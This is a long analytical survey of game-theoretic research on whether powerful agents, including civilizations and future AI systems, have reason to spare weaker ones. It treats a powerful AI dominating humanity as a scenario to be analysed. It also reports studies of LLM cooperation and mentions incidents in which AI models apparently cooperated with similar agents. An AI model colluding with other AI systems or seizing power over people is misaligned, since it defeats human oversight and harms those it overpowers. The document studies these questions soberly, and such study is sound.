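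Now suppose everybody knows that A is the strongest civilization there will ever be. A gets 3 by exploiting B and 2 by sparing it, and nobody will come later to punish A, so it exploits B however well B has behaved. B can predict this, and since it will get 0 from A either way, it exploits C for 3 instead of sparing it for 2. C can predict that B will exploit it however it treats D, so it exploits D, and D exploits E for the same reason. B's *q* is 0 even though a stronger civilization is certain to come, because that civilization won't apply the rule. Universal exploitation is now the only subgame-perfect equilibrium. Only A prefers it to universal restraint. A gets 3 instead of 2, while B, C and D each get 3 instead of 4, and E gets 0 instead of 2.

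The chain can also break in the middle. Suppose the line extends endlessly above A, and every civilization has a *q* of 0.9 except C, which is so remote that its *q* is only 0.4. C gets 3 by exploiting D and 2.8 by sparing it. D knows that C will exploit it regardless, so D's *q* falls from 0.9 to 0, and D exploits E. The civilizations above C still have reason to spare one another, but E is safe only if *q* is at least one half at every rank above it.

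The rule that excuses punishers can even hide the break. When B arrives, it finds that C exploited D and that D had exploited E, so C looks like a punisher and B spares it.

### The hungry lions

In the line of civilizations, an exploiter is in danger only if a stronger agent knows and cares about what it did. *King of the Hill* (Dufwenberg and Van Essen, 2016) describes an old puzzle in which exploitation is dangerous in itself. Hungry lions stand in a line in front of a sleeping lamb. The lion at the front may eat the lamb, but if it does, it turns into a sleeping lamb, and the next lion may eat it. Every lion would most like to eat and survive, and would rather go hungry than die.

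A single lion eats the lamb. If there are two, the lion at the front leaves the lamb alone, because the lion behind could then safely eat it. If there are three, the lion at the front can safely eat the lamb, because the next lion would then be at the front of a line of two and would hold back. Each additional lion reverses the outcome, so the lamb survives if the number of lions is even and dies if it is odd.

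Suppose E is the lamb and D, C, B and A are the lions. With four lions, E survives. If A leaves, or a fifth lion joins the line behind A, D eats E. E also may not know how many lions there are. So knowing that there are stronger agents above D does little to help E predict whether D will spare it, and adding another can harm E.

The lions have one advantage over the civilizations, which is that a lion that doesn't eat is in no danger from those behind it. This is why some lions hold back even though everybody knows which lion is last. In the line of civilizations, A harms B whether B has behaved well or badly. The threat of punishment by a stronger civilization protects E only if D can avoid that punishment by leaving E alone.

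As with the lions, odd and even numbers can matter in truels, which are duels among three people. Kilgour and Brams found in *Backward Induction is not Robust* that the outcome of a truel can depend on whether the number of rounds is odd or even, and on whether the players are sure when the game will end.

Dufwenberg and Van Essen calculated that the theoretical solution remains a lion's best choice as long as it thinks the next lion is at least 50% likely to follow it too. In another version they studied, all the remaining players can attack at once and chance picks one of those who do. The required probability is then about 77% with three or four players and 86% with five.

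They tested both versions on students, with "kings of the hill" in place of lions. A player received $8 for holding the hill at the end, $4 for never having taken it and $0 for having lost it. Each student wrote down what they would do in every position. In the version with a line, 87% of plans matched the theory with two players, but only 24% with three and 19% with four. Playing the two-player game first raised the last two figures to 59% and 43%. Most of the mistakes were cautious. In the three-player line, where the first player should attack, 9 of the 21 inexperienced students would have attacked only from the last position and 5 would never have attacked, so a lamb would have been much safer facing three of them than three perfect reasoners.

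### Lines with no end and short memories

The unravelling from A downward requires a last civilization. Economists model lines without one as *overlapping generations* games, in which each player lives for a limited time but newcomers arrive before their elders leave, as in a family or a firm. Kandori (1992), in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*, proved that such players can sustain approximately any mutually beneficial outcome if they live and overlap for long enough. Mortality alone doesn't destroy cooperation, because some players always have future benefits to lose.

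However, Kandori assumed that the players know everything that happened before them. Bhaskar (1998), in *Informational Constraints and the Overlapping Generations Model*, dropped this assumption in a model where each generation can make transfers to another. He found that even mild limits on information rule out transfers if the players don't randomize.

Suppose each civilization in the line can see only what the one just below it did. C sees whether D was kind or cruel to E. B will later see what C did to D, but it won't know how D had treated E, so it can't tell whether C was punishing D or preying on it. C can therefore expect the same results from sparing or attacking D whether D was kind or cruel. If C does better by sparing a kind D, it also does better by sparing a cruel one, so D has no reason to be kind.

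C can treat the two cases differently only if it is exactly indifferent between sparing and exploiting. It can be indifferent if civilizations randomize. Suppose each one always spares a kind predecessor and spares a cruel one half the time. C expects 2 + 2 = 4 from sparing D and 3 + 1 = 4 from exploiting it, so it loses nothing by following the rule. Bhaskar found that mixed strategies can sustain transfers even when players know very little about the past. But these equilibria break down if each player's payoffs vary slightly at random. If C slightly likes or dislikes conquest, it is no longer indifferent, and it does what it prefers whatever D did.

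A longer memory doesn't solve the problem if it is still finite, only one player moves at a time and payoffs contain small private disturbances, as Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2013) proved in *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Sequential Games with Finite Social Memory*. Say each civilization can see the last ten encounters. The next civilization won't see the oldest of these, so nobody will reward or punish C for responding to it, and C ignores it. But if everybody ignores what happened ten encounters ago, the same argument applies to what happened nine encounters ago, and so on until C ignores the whole past. The argument fails if two players move at the same time, because each can give the other a reason to respond to the past. Yoon (2001), in *An Anti-folk Theorem in Overlapping Generations Games with Limited Observability*, likewise found that cooperation fails in certain classes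 of games when newcomers see only recent history.

B can't rely on C's account of what D did, because C has an obvious reason to say that D deserved it, whether or not that's true. A reliable record would have to come from somebody with less at stake.

A record's contents matter as well as how far back it goes. In *Observations on Cooperation*, Heller and Mohlin (2018) studied a large population whose members meet at random to play a prisoner's dilemma after seeing a few of their partner's past actions. They added a small number of people who behave in a fixed way whatever the incentives, which broke the mechanisms that earlier theorists had proposed. Cooperation survived in every version of the dilemma only when people saw how their partner had treated cooperators but not how the partner had treated defectors. Because such a record leaves out actions against defectors, an agent can punish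 a defector without harming its reputation with the next agent it meets. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (2024) shows that, in some games, people can sustain cooperation even when they choose which of their past actions to disclose, provided that their expected lifespans are neither too short nor too long.

*Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (Li and Lukyanov, 2025) reduces the record to a single mark, called a stigma. Each player has one encounter when young and one when old. A young player who cheats a cooperating partner carries the stigma into old age, where only the next partner sees it. Some players are honest, which means they always cooperate with unmarked partners and defect against marked ones. The rest are strategic and always defect when old, since they have no future encounters, but they may cooperate when young to keep a clean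 record.

The result depends on how many players are honest and how tempting cheating is. If cheating a cooperator yields 1.5 times as much as mutual cooperation, all young strategic players cooperate with unmarked partners when at least half the population is honest, and none do when a third or less is. If cheating yields three times as much and between a half and two thirds of the population is honest, either outcome can occur, depending on what players expect of one another. Clearing some of the marks before the next encounter weakens the incentive to cooperate, and if all are cleared, every strategic player defects.

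A similar share of principled agents would stop the unravelling in the line of civilizations. Suppose each civilization, including A, has a chance *h* of following the rule on principle, even when doing so isn't in its interest. B's *q* is then *h*. If *h* is at least one half, B spares a well-behaved C whether or not B is principled, and everyone below B also has reason to show restraint. If *h* is less than one half, an unprincipled B exploits C, so C's *q* is also *h*, and the unravelling continues down to E.

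### What people do in such a line

Offerman and colleagues studied the pension game, which the economist Peter Hammond had used to show how each generation might support the one before it. Hammond thought it reasonable to expect players to see that the cooperative equilibrium was in their interest and settle on it. The experiment gave them a good chance to do so, because they saw all earlier choices and nobody knew who would be last. After each choice, there was a 90% chance that the line would continue. A player who treated their predecessor well received 50 guilders if the next player treated them well and 15 otherwise. A player who treated their predecessor badly received 70 or 30 in the same two cases.

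Only 16% of choices were cooperative. In other sessions, players first read a recommendation to follow the grim trigger, with an explanation of why it was in everybody's interest. Cooperation rose to 37%, but cooperators in these sessions still earned less, averaging 36 guilders while the others averaged 42.50. The next player cooperated 60% of the time after a cooperative choice and 29% of the time after an uncooperative one. Cooperating thus raised the chance that the next player would cooperate by 31 percentage points, but in the line of civilizations, good behaviour would have to raise C's chance of being spared by 50 points to be worthwhile.

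Participants also wrote down complete strategies. Even after the recommendation, 42% of them chose never to cooperate. When Offerman and colleagues combined the strategies in simulated lines, cooperation began at 37% and soon fell to 7%, because each player who never cooperated caused all the later players using the grim trigger to defect. Replacing the recommended strategy with simple copying hardly helped. Replacing it with the rule that excuses punishers raised average cooperation to 23%, which would still leave most weak agents unprotected. Some participants seem to have found the grim trigger too harsh in practice. On five occasions, someone who had adopted it cooperated when it required them to defect, although defecting would have paid more immediately.

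People may be generous in such lines for reasons unrelated to punishment. *Transfers and reciprocity in overlapping generations experiments* reports fairly high voluntary transfers, which depended little on whether later players could see what earlier ones had given. Overlap between generations also seems to add little cooperation by itself. *An experiment on cooperation in ongoing organizations* (2018) compared two-member groups that replaced one member at a time with groups that replaced both at once. Newcomers to the overlapping groups considered the group's history, but the evidence that these groups cooperated more was weak at best. A weak agent might be safe among people like these, but mostly because they are generous.

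### Can the chain survive a strongest agent?

If a known last agent causes the unravelling, agents who don't know whether they are last may behave better. *Cooperation in Social Dilemmas through Position Uncertainty* (Gallice and Monzón, 2018) analysed a finite line of *n* players who each decide whether to pay 1 unit into a common fund. The fund grows by a factor of *r*, and the players share it equally. Each player sees what the previous *m* players did and contributes unless one of them defected.

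Take ten players, an *r* of 2.5 and an *m* of 1. If everybody contributes, each of them gains 1.5. A player who knows that she is tenth would get 2.25 by keeping her unit, and from there contribution would unravel. But suppose she knows only that the player before her contributed. She is equally likely to be in any position from second to tenth, so on average five players have already contributed. If she defects and everybody after her does the same, she can expect 1.25. She therefore contributes. In general, full contribution is an equilibrium when

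*r* ≥ 2 × [1 + (*m* − 1)/(*n* − *m* + 1)]

and nobody contributes when *r* is lower. With ten players, the threshold is 2 if each sees one predecessor and about 3.3 if each sees five. Seeing more of the past makes cooperation harder here because it tells players more about how late in the line they are.

The same doubt would encourage restraint in the line of civilizations. Suppose D, C, B and A each think they are equally likely to hold any of the four positions. Each then sees a three-in-four chance that somebody stronger is still to come. Restraint is worth 2 + 2 × 0.75 = 3.5 and exploitation is worth 3, so all four hold back.

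But an agent can usually learn more about its rank than a player in an anonymous line can learn about its position. A can search for a stronger agent, and B can observe A. Gallice and Monzón found that full contribution is still possible if players receive imperfect hints about their positions, but only with a higher *r*. If A becomes more than 50% confident that it is the strongest, it no longer has enough reason to spare B, unless it fears a stronger agent it has never met. If B knows this about A, B loses its reason to spare C.

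A may also have little to gain from exploitation. If exploiting B were worth only 0.1 more to A than sparing it, a mild preference for leaving others in peace would be enough to restrain A. But this wouldn't protect C, because if A spares B no matter what, B gets 5 by exploiting C and only 4 by sparing it. To protect C, A has to spare B only when B spares C, so it has to care about how B treats C. An A that gains almost nothing from exploiting B also gains almost nothing from punishing it, and might not bother to find out what B has done.

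D looks safer if both of C's superiors, A and B, can punish C for exploiting D. Suppose each has a 30% chance of learning about the exploitation and punishing it. One superior isn't enough to deter C, but with two, the chance that at least one will act is 1 − 0.7² = 51%, which is just enough. This assumes that A and B act independently, and that being punished by both is no worse for C than being punished by one.

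Now suppose that each superior has a 30% chance of following the rule and otherwise exploits C whatever C has done. A well-behaved C escapes only if both superiors follow the rule, a 9% chance, compared with 30% if there were only one superior. The extra superior therefore gives C less reason to show restraint, which makes D less safe. Even in the more favourable case, A has no superior and B has only one, so the added protection does least to restrain the agents that can do the most damage, unless weaker agents can combine against them.

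## Can reputation or fear of an unknown stronger agent replace a known one?

In the line of civilizations, everyone lost their protection because A knew that nobody stronger would ever come. In practice, A could be wrong. A stronger civilization might exist beyond the range of A's telescopes, and it might care how A has treated B. If A worried about this enough to spare a well-behaved B, the rule would hold again all the way down to E, whose protection would depend on an agent that nobody has met.

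### Sparing the weak as insurance

Ryo defended this idea as a kind of insurance in 2024, in comments on the online forum LessWrong (*All of Ryo's Comments + Replies*). Any agent, however strong, runs some risk of meeting a stronger one. It can prepare by adopting a rule of treating weaker agents well, because stronger agents that have reasoned the same way will recognize that it follows the rule and treat it well in turn. The agents that follow the rule form an alliance, which an agent can join without having met another member. Since every agent faces the same risk, Ryo expects this alliance to attract more members than any other.

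Ryo argues against an alliance that admits only the powerful, which powerful agents might prefer, because any agent that sets the cutoff just below itself should expect stronger agents to do the same and exclude it. The argument draws on *Acausal normalcy*, an essay suggesting that agents with no contact could still work out which norms would be broadly acceptable to all of them, and that human moral philosophy has long been doing roughly this.

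Ryo's argument combines two reasons for restraint, and either can hold without the other. A stronger agent might find out what A did and respond to it, which is ordinary deterrence with a very uncertain *p*. A's choice might also be evidence of how stronger agents choose, if they think as A does. That would be a reason to spare B even if nobody ever found out.

### Choosing as if others will choose alike

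Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, introduced the word *superrationality* in 1983 for choosing on the assumption that similar reasoners will reach the same conclusion. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, by Oesterheld, gives the fuller statement for agents of unequal power, starting from one of Hofstadter's games. Twenty people each receive a letter and must answer C or D. Each C adds $2 to everybody else's payoff, while each D adds $5 to the sender's own. Sending D therefore earns a player $5 more whatever the others do, but each player gets $38 if all 20 send C and only $5 if all send D. If the 20 were exact copies of one another, their answers would have to match, so each would get either $38 or $5.

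The participants needn't be exact copies. Suppose someone who sends C should think each of the 19 others is 20 percentage points more likely to send C too. That raises the amount they can expect to receive by 19 × $2 × 0.2 = $7.60, more than the $5 they give up.

This reasoning is controversial. Under *causal decision theory*, an agent considers only what its choice causes, and one participant's letter has no effect on the others. Under *evidential decision theory*, an agent also considers what its choice is evidence of, including how similar people are probably choosing. In a survey of philosophers that Oesterheld cites, about 30% gave the causal answer to the best-known test case and about 20% gave the evidential one.

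Oesterheld's donation ladder applies the idea to agents who can't repay each other. Each person on a long list can give the next person $5 or keep $2, and nobody knows their own position. If any two of them make the same choice 80% of the time, someone who gives can be 80% confident that the previous person gave too, compared with 20% for someone who keeps the $2. Giving therefore costs $2 but raises the amount they can expect to receive by $3.

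The line of civilizations is less favourable, because C's choice has to shift its chance of being spared by 50 percentage points. If similar civilizations choose alike 80% of the time, the shift is 60 points when a stronger civilization comes and zero when none does. For the expected shift to reach 50 points, C must be at least 83% sure that one will come.

If agents know their positions on the ladder, cooperation breaks down from the top, as it did in the line. Oesterheld concludes that ignorance helps here. In one of his examples, civilizations of very different strength conceal themselves, so none of them learns that it is the strongest. His other remedy is *updatelessness*, which means following the policy one would have chosen before learning one's position. An updateless A would go on sparing B even after discovering that nobody was above it. This is the only version of the argument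 that still works when the strongest agent is known, but A must have the disposition before it learns its rank, because afterwards it has no selfish reason to acquire it. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) similarly argues that some deals benefit both sides only while neither knows how things will turn out.

Oesterheld thinks superrationality matters little for dealings on Earth, where agents usually have better evidence about one another than their own choices provide. He would also leave out agents that don't reason superrationally, since a superrational agent can exclude them without giving others like itself a reason to exclude it. Hume's weak but rational creatures might therefore qualify for protection, but most animals wouldn't. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, a later introduction to the idea, notes that an agent's choice is weaker evidence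 of what others will choose the more they differ from it, and an agent stronger than A may have a mind quite unlike A's. *Report on modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* shows that cooperators must all maximize the same weighted sum of their interests to reach an outcome where nobody can gain without someone else losing. That requirement alone doesn't set the weights, so how much the weak get is unsettled even among superrational agents.

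Some AI systems appear to reason this way. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave nine language models a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and a score for how similar the other player was. Six of the nine always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, often because it treated the other player as a separate decision-maker it couldn't influence. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% and not at all at 100%. The models' written reasoning was mostly selfish, with hardly any mention of the common good.

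This cooperation only weakly supports the insurance argument, because Gemini and Claude models responded even to scores that were random noise, and models judging their own similarity to others tended to overestimate it. The players were also equals, so none had to decide whether to spare a weaker one. It is even harder to tell why AI agents help each other outside the laboratory. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) points to recent security incidents in which OpenAI models showed a strong tendency to cooperate with similar agents, and argues that the public evidence can't show whether they valued the others' success or were using them for their own ends.

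### The lion who sees no dragons

One critic of Ryo's argument imagined a lion being told to spare gazelles because dragons might punish it. The lion sees no dragons in a big, empty universe and keeps eating gazelles. Ryo replies that nobody has solved the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why such a large and old universe shows no sign of other civilizations. Until somebody does, nobody can rule out meeting a stronger agent in the next few billion years, and a single meeting could be fatal. Ryo suggests that keeping humans on a small "island" would be a very small sacrifice for a powerful AI by comparison.

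A small sacrifice can be worth making to avoid even a remote chance of an enormous loss, but only if the sacrifice makes the loss less likely. A dragon might eat every lion it meets, or none of them, or only those that spare gazelles. However common dragons are, the lion has no selfish reason to be merciful unless it has grounds for thinking that dragons reward mercy more often than they punish it. Superrationality supplies such grounds only if dragons think like lions. The argument is persuasive because mercy requires so little of the lion, but this also limits what the weak can expect. An AI that only half believed the argument might concede the minimum, and Ryo accepts that the result for humans would then be neither apocalyptic nor utopian. Humans would survive, but probably without fair terms.

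Another critic said that Ryo had ignored the resources needed to form and maintain alliances, since some members may use more than they can ever return. Ryo answered that weak members take little to protect and strong members can support themselves. This answer is reasonable about leaving the weak alone but less convincing about enforcement, because the alliance also has to find out who has treated whom well, across great distances and despite deception. Ryo hopes for investigation networks and cryptographic proofs, and concedes that the resources needed for communication and monitoring are a crucial point. Cryptographic proofs can show that nobody has altered a record, but they don't help with events that nobody recorded.

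The same critic pointed out that an agent that knows it is the strongest anywhere doesn't need insurance, and that every weaker agent can work this out. Ryo thinks this is almost impossible to know in a universe about 13.8 billion years old, especially since the agent would also have to be sure that it wasn't living in a simulation. That seems right, but in the line of civilizations A only had to be more than 50% confident, not certain, to exploit B. If exploiting B gained A only 0.1 instead of 1, a 5% chance of punishment would be enough to restrain it. The argument is therefore strongest when A has little to gain from B, and fails long before A is certain when A has a lot to gain. Ryo grants that some answers to the Fermi paradox would justify ignoring the argument, such as intelligent life being very rare in a universe whose expansion limits how far anyone can travel.

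The objection that seems hardest to answer is that selection may favour ruthlessness. If two civilizations start out equal, the one that seizes whatever it can may be stronger when they meet than the one that makes sacrifices for weaker neighbours. In the lion analogy, lions that don't believe in dragons eat more gazelles and have more cubs. Ryo responds that the alliance should concentrate on growth and defence at first, protect its weak members with few resources, and pool knowledge when its members meet. Whether this is enough depends on the kind of sacrifice. A civilization that sets aside 1% of its territory once, and otherwise grows as fast as its rival, stays 1% smaller. But if seizing everything raises growth from 10% to 11% per period, the ruthless civilization is about 2.5 times as large after 100 periods. Ryo admits that it isn't obvious which side would win.

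### Strategies that everyone can read

A strong agent can't tell what an unknown, stronger agent would reward. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) studied what happens when agents can read one another's strategies. One player, the dictator, holds 60 units and either splits them equally with a recipient or keeps them all. The recipient can do nothing about the decision once it is made, but each player's strategy is a short text in ordinary English, and the dictator's decision can depend on the recipient's text. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both texts and works out what the dictator's strategy requires.

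Receiving *v* units is worth ln(1 + *v*), so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. The dictator loses δ = ln 61 − ln 31, or about 0.68, by sharing, and the recipient gains *g* = ln 31, or about 3.43. The exchange rate *g*/δ is about 5.07, so receiving one share makes up for giving five.

Glass entered nine strategies. Each met all nine, including a copy of itself, once as dictator and once as recipient.

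| Strategy | Rule when dictator | Shares given | Shares received | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Share with those who would share with it | 8 | 8 | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | Share with cooperators, but take from the selfish and from anyone generous to the selfish | 3 | 7 | 59.0 |
| Chivalry | Treat others as they would treat someone who always shares | 5 | 7 | 57.7 |
| Conditional cooperator | Share with those who follow norms of reciprocity | 7 | 7 | 56.3 |
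| Anti-exploiter | Share with those who seem cooperative or kind | 8 | 7 | 55.6 |
| Universalizability | Share if copies of the recipient would share with each other | 8 | 7 | 55.6 |
| Intelligence | Share if the recipient's choices depend on whom it faces | 7 | 6 | 52.9 |
| Generous | Always share | 9 | 5 | 48.1 |
| Selfish | Always take | 0 | 1 | 40.4 |

A strategy that always took and never received a share would score 37.0. Each share given subtracts 0.68 from this, and each share received adds 3.43. Selfish loses nothing by sharing, but only Generous shares with it. Mirror loses about 5.4 by giving eight shares and gains 27.5 from the shares it receives. Generous does poorly because Selfish takes from it and three other strategies don't share with a strategy that shares unconditionally.

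Chivalry is the closest of the nine to retaliation passed down the ranks. It takes from anyone who would exploit an innocent who always shares. The Cooperation coalition takes from such innocents, because sharing with the selfish rewards them for staying selfish. Chivalry therefore takes from the coalition, and the coalition takes from Chivalry for being generous to those who are generous to the selfish. Both share with ordinary cooperators and punish defectors, but they treat each other as offenders, and together they lose about 5.5 in every pair of encounters compared with sharing. Glass suggests that a failed first contact might more realistically involve two such enforcers than a predator and its prey.

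Whether harmless agents survive depends largely on which rule prevails. Glass modelled populations in which strategies become more common the more they earn, and found two stable outcomes under strong selection. From about 80% of random starting points, Mirror, the coalition and Conditional cooperator each ended up with a third of the population, and Generous almost disappeared. From the other 20%, Chivalry became established and Generous survived. A player gains δ by exploiting one innocent and loses *g* for each share it no longer receives from a Chivalry player, so it gains overall only if there are more than about five innocents for every Chivalry player. But with endowments below about 26 units, Chivalry can't persist. In most of these populations, a weak agent would have done badly by being kind to everybody in the hope of impressing an unknown stronger agent.

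GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same verdict as the judge in 79 of 81 cases, and Claude Fable 5 did so in 78. The judge did influence the outcome when two Mirrors met. Each Mirror shares if the other would, so their texts are consistent with both sharing or both taking. The judge chose sharing because it read the texts as cooperative in spirit.

The players also took turns at being powerful, which limits what the result implies for a lasting hierarchy. A permanent dictator would lose 0.68 each time it shared and never receive a share, so Selfish would be its best strategy. For sharing to be worthwhile, an agent facing a Mirror-like reader needs a chance *r* of being the recipient such that *r* × *g* ≥ (1 − *r*) × δ. At Glass's exchange rate, *r* has to be about 16.5%. If a second unit were always worth as much as the first, the exchange rate would be 1 and *r* would have to be 50%. Readable strategies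 therefore don't remove the need for somebody stronger. Diminishing returns lower the required chance, and Glass acknowledges that every cooperative conclusion depends on them.

### Reputation without readable strategies

Glass assumed the published texts were accurate, whereas a real agent may present itself as more cooperative than it is. Its past behaviour is harder to fake, but also harder to interpret. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* reports how well reputation worked among the six language models in CoopEval, on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates). The models scored 0.072 without any mechanism, 0.587 when they played the same partner repeatedly and 0.321 when they could see a partner's recent record. Adding the records of the partner's former partners, which should help to separate punishers from aggressors, reduced that last score to 0.227.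 The models' written reasoning often expressed uncertainty about what others intended. They also had no way to agree on a norm for interpreting the records, so a better design might raise the score.

Simulated agents have cooperated more when their designers built in a way to interpret behaviour. In *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, Kleiman-Weiner et al. (2025) found that agents that reason about other players' minds could sustain cooperation even in one-off encounters, as long as others were watching.

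Joseph Chu's simulation adds a reputation for aggression to repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which the strong can kill the weak. Players' points determine their power, and a player whose points fall to zero dies. A player who defects first against a non-aggressor is publicly labelled an aggressor. An "opportunist" defects against weaker players and plays tit-for-tat with everyone else. An "avenger" never forgives a defection against itself and also retaliates against labelled aggressors who attacked others.

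With avengers present, cooperative players reliably won if the game lasted long enough. Without them, some runs ended with an opportunist as the only survivor. Milder enforcers, who opened by defecting against aggressors but otherwise played tit-for-tat, weren't enough to prevent this. In Chu's default setting of 150 players, about 15 of the 60 cooperative players were alive after 200 rounds, compared with fewer than 1% of the other 90. When 50 avengers faced 50 opportunists, an average of 25 avengers and no opportunists survived.

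Chu later replaced the universal label with alliances, in which anyone who attacked one member became an enemy of all the others, and the result hardly changed. Opportunists also won only slightly more often even when there was a 50% chance that others would mistake the victim for the attacker, perhaps because a habitual aggressor is eventually caught.

These rough results from a simple model compare groups of players, so they don't show whether one cooperative player would do better by becoming an opportunist while the rest stayed as they were. Someone asked Chu why agents would settle on this test of who deserves punishment rather than another, which is the question that divides Chivalry from the Cooperation coalition. Chu answered that adopting it greatly improves their odds of survival, but that is only true once enough others have adopted it. The avengers are ordinary players willing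 to fight on someone else's behalf, so their success doesn't depend on an unknown superior either. They can stop an opportunist only while it is still weak enough for them to hurt.

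## Do rivals of similar strength protect the weak or combine against them?

Chu's avengers punished aggressors even when someone else was the victim, but real rivals may be more self-interested. If C takes from D, an agent about as strong as C might defend D to stop C from growing stronger, or it might help C and ask for half of what C takes. Its choice depends largely on what it expects C to do next.

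### What the weak keep in the jungle

The simplest case has no alliances. *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) describes a society whose members all know who is stronger than whom. Any agent can take whatever a weaker agent holds without losing anything. A *jungle equilibrium* is a division of goods in which no agent can do better by taking unclaimed goods or a weaker agent's goods. One such division results when A, the strongest, takes what it wants most, B then chooses from what is left, and so on down to E.

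Suppose there are 20 loaves and each agent can eat at most 6. A, B and C take 6 each, D gets 2 and E gets nothing. If A's appetite grows to 14, A takes 14 and B takes 6, so C and D now get nothing either, although the ranking of strength hasn't changed. The weak keep only what the strong can't use or don't want. Piccione and Rubinstein acknowledge that the strongest agent would take everything if its consumption had no limit. They defend the limit as a physical fact about consumption, but agree that the desire for wealth probably has no such limit. The same might be true of an agent that could turn any resource into more power.

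Under standard assumptions, the jungle equilibrium is efficient, which means that nobody could gain without somebody else losing. This does little for E, since any loaf it received would have to come from someone who wanted to eat it. When agents also produce goods, the equilibrium can be inefficient. Piccione notes that a strong agent may meet its own needs in a way that leaves the weak with less than they could have had. For example, if A can bake its bread with wood from either of two forests and doesn't care which, it may burn wood from the only one that matters to D.

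Rubinstein points out that all this can happen peacefully, because when everybody knows who is stronger, the strong can persuade the weak to hand over their goods. He describes the model as a rhetorical exercise, meant to show students that a market's outcome depends on who owned what at the start, much as the jungle's outcome depends on who is strong.

In *The Market and the Jungle*, Carbajal, Gallardo and Martinelli (2026) compared the two systems when people choose their occupations before chance decides their rank in the jungle. If people have the same occupations in both, the market does at least as well in total, because no institution in the jungle enforces payments. Suppose A values a boat at 5 and B values it at 9. In a market, A could sell the boat to B for 7, and each would gain 2. In the jungle, if A is stronger, A takes the boat and keeps it.

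If occupations can differ, the market still does at least as well in total, as long as every occupation in the jungle is also open to people in the market and no individual can affect prices. When either condition fails, some people may prefer the jungle, such as those whom law or stigma keeps out of market work. Carbajal and colleagues cite research from eastern Congo which found that some forms of armed rule improved household welfare. But E can't buy safety in the jungle, because A can take whatever E offers, so E needs somebody to have a reason to take its side.

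### The fear of being next

*Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), by Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, studies coalitions, which Piccione and Rubinstein left for later work. In its basic model, each agent has a fixed amount of power, and any group with more than half of the total can permanently remove everybody else. The survivors share the resources in proportion to their power. Some of them may then turn on the rest, because nobody can make a binding promise to spare a partner.

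Suppose three self-interested agents have powers of 3, 4 and 5, and removing one requires more than half of the total power. No agent can do this alone, but any two can. If the agents with 4 and 5 removed the agent with 3, the agent with 5 would have more than half of the remaining 9 and would remove its partner. The agent with 4 can foresee this, so it refuses to join. The agent with 3 has the same reason to refuse an alliance with either of the others, so all three survive.

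Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin call a coalition *self-enforcing* if no self-enforcing group inside it is strong enough to remove the rest. A single agent always qualifies, so one can apply the definition to pairs, then to groups of three, and so on. In their model, the survivors are the least powerful self-enforcing coalition that holds more than half of the total power, because each member gets a larger share than in a more powerful coalition. If no smaller coalition qualifies, everybody survives.

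If the strongest agent grows from 5 to 8, it can remove the other two without help, because they have only 7 between them. The protection ends suddenly. All three survive when the strongest has 5, 6 or 7, but only the strongest survives when it has 8.

Equal power is more dangerous than power of 3, 4 and 5. If all three agents have 4, any two of them can remove the third. Neither survivor can then remove the other, because that takes more than half of the power and each has exactly half. Two agents therefore have no reason to spare the third.

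This depends on how many agents there are. Two agents both survive if they are equal, but otherwise the stronger removes the weaker. Four equal agents also survive, because if three removed the fourth, one of those three would soon be removed too. But if the four are very slightly unequal, the weakest three can safely remove the strongest. The same reasoning shows that exactly equal agents all survive in groups of 1, 2, 4 or 8, and very slightly unequal ones in groups of 1, 3, 7 or 15. As with the hungry lions, a weak agent would have to know exactly how many others there were to tell whether it was safe.

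### A stronger leader can save the weakest or doom it

The same definitions give surprising results for the ranking of five agents with strengths of 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6. The table shows what happens as A grows stronger and the other four stay the same.

| A's strength | Total strength | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | C, D and E |
| 12 | 42 | B, D and E |
| 16 | 46 | B, C and D |
| 20 | 50 | All five |
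| 31 | 61 | A alone |

When A has 10, the three weakest agents (C, D and E) hold 21 of the 40 units of strength. They can remove A and B, and then none of them is strong enough to remove the other two. When A has 12, their 21 units are no longer more than half of the total, so B replaces C in the winning coalition. By the time A has 16, E is too weak to be included.

When A's strength is 20, all five agents are safe. The other four could remove A together, but B won't join because C, D and E would then remove B. Without B, those three are too weak to remove A. A won't join B, C and D in removing E, because those three could then remove A. Nobody would join A in a group of two or three, because A would remove its partners next. At 31, A is stronger than the other four combined, so they can't remove it.

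E's fate changes three times in the table, although its own strength never changes. These results assume that every agent knows the others' exact strength, reasons perfectly and can remove rivals without loss, so they shouldn't be taken as predictions about real conflicts. A small error about A's strength would change who attacks whom. Two parts of the argument seem more robust: that an agent has reason to refuse an alliance if it would be the next victim, and that nothing restrains an agent that can defeat all the others together.

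### When wealth is power

In the 3-4-5 example, the victim's power disappears with the victim, but attackers often grow stronger by taking land, money or machines. The economist James Jordan studied this in *Pillage and property* (2006), which introduced *pillage games*. In these games, any coalition can rob a less powerful one, always succeeding and without losing anything, and what it takes can add to its power.

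Rowat and Kerber (2014), in *Sufficient conditions for unique stable sets in three agent pillage games*, describe several ways to measure a coalition's power. The simplest is its members' total wealth. One division of wealth can replace another if the agents who would gain from the change already have more power together than those who would lose. Agents whose wealth would stay the same don't take part.

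Suppose three agents have 3, 4 and 5 units of wealth. The two richer agents can take all 3 of the poorest agent's units and split them so that each ends up with 6. Since they are then equal, neither can rob the other, and the alliance is safe for both. In the earlier example, the agent with 4 refused to join because its partner would still have been stronger afterwards.

*Strictly monotonic multidimensional sequences and stable sets in pillage games* (Saxton, 2011) defines a *stable set* as a collection of divisions in which no division can replace another, while any division outside the collection can be replaced by one inside it. For three agents with 12 units in total, the stable divisions are 12-0-0, 6-6-0 and 6-3-3, with the shares going to the agents in any order.

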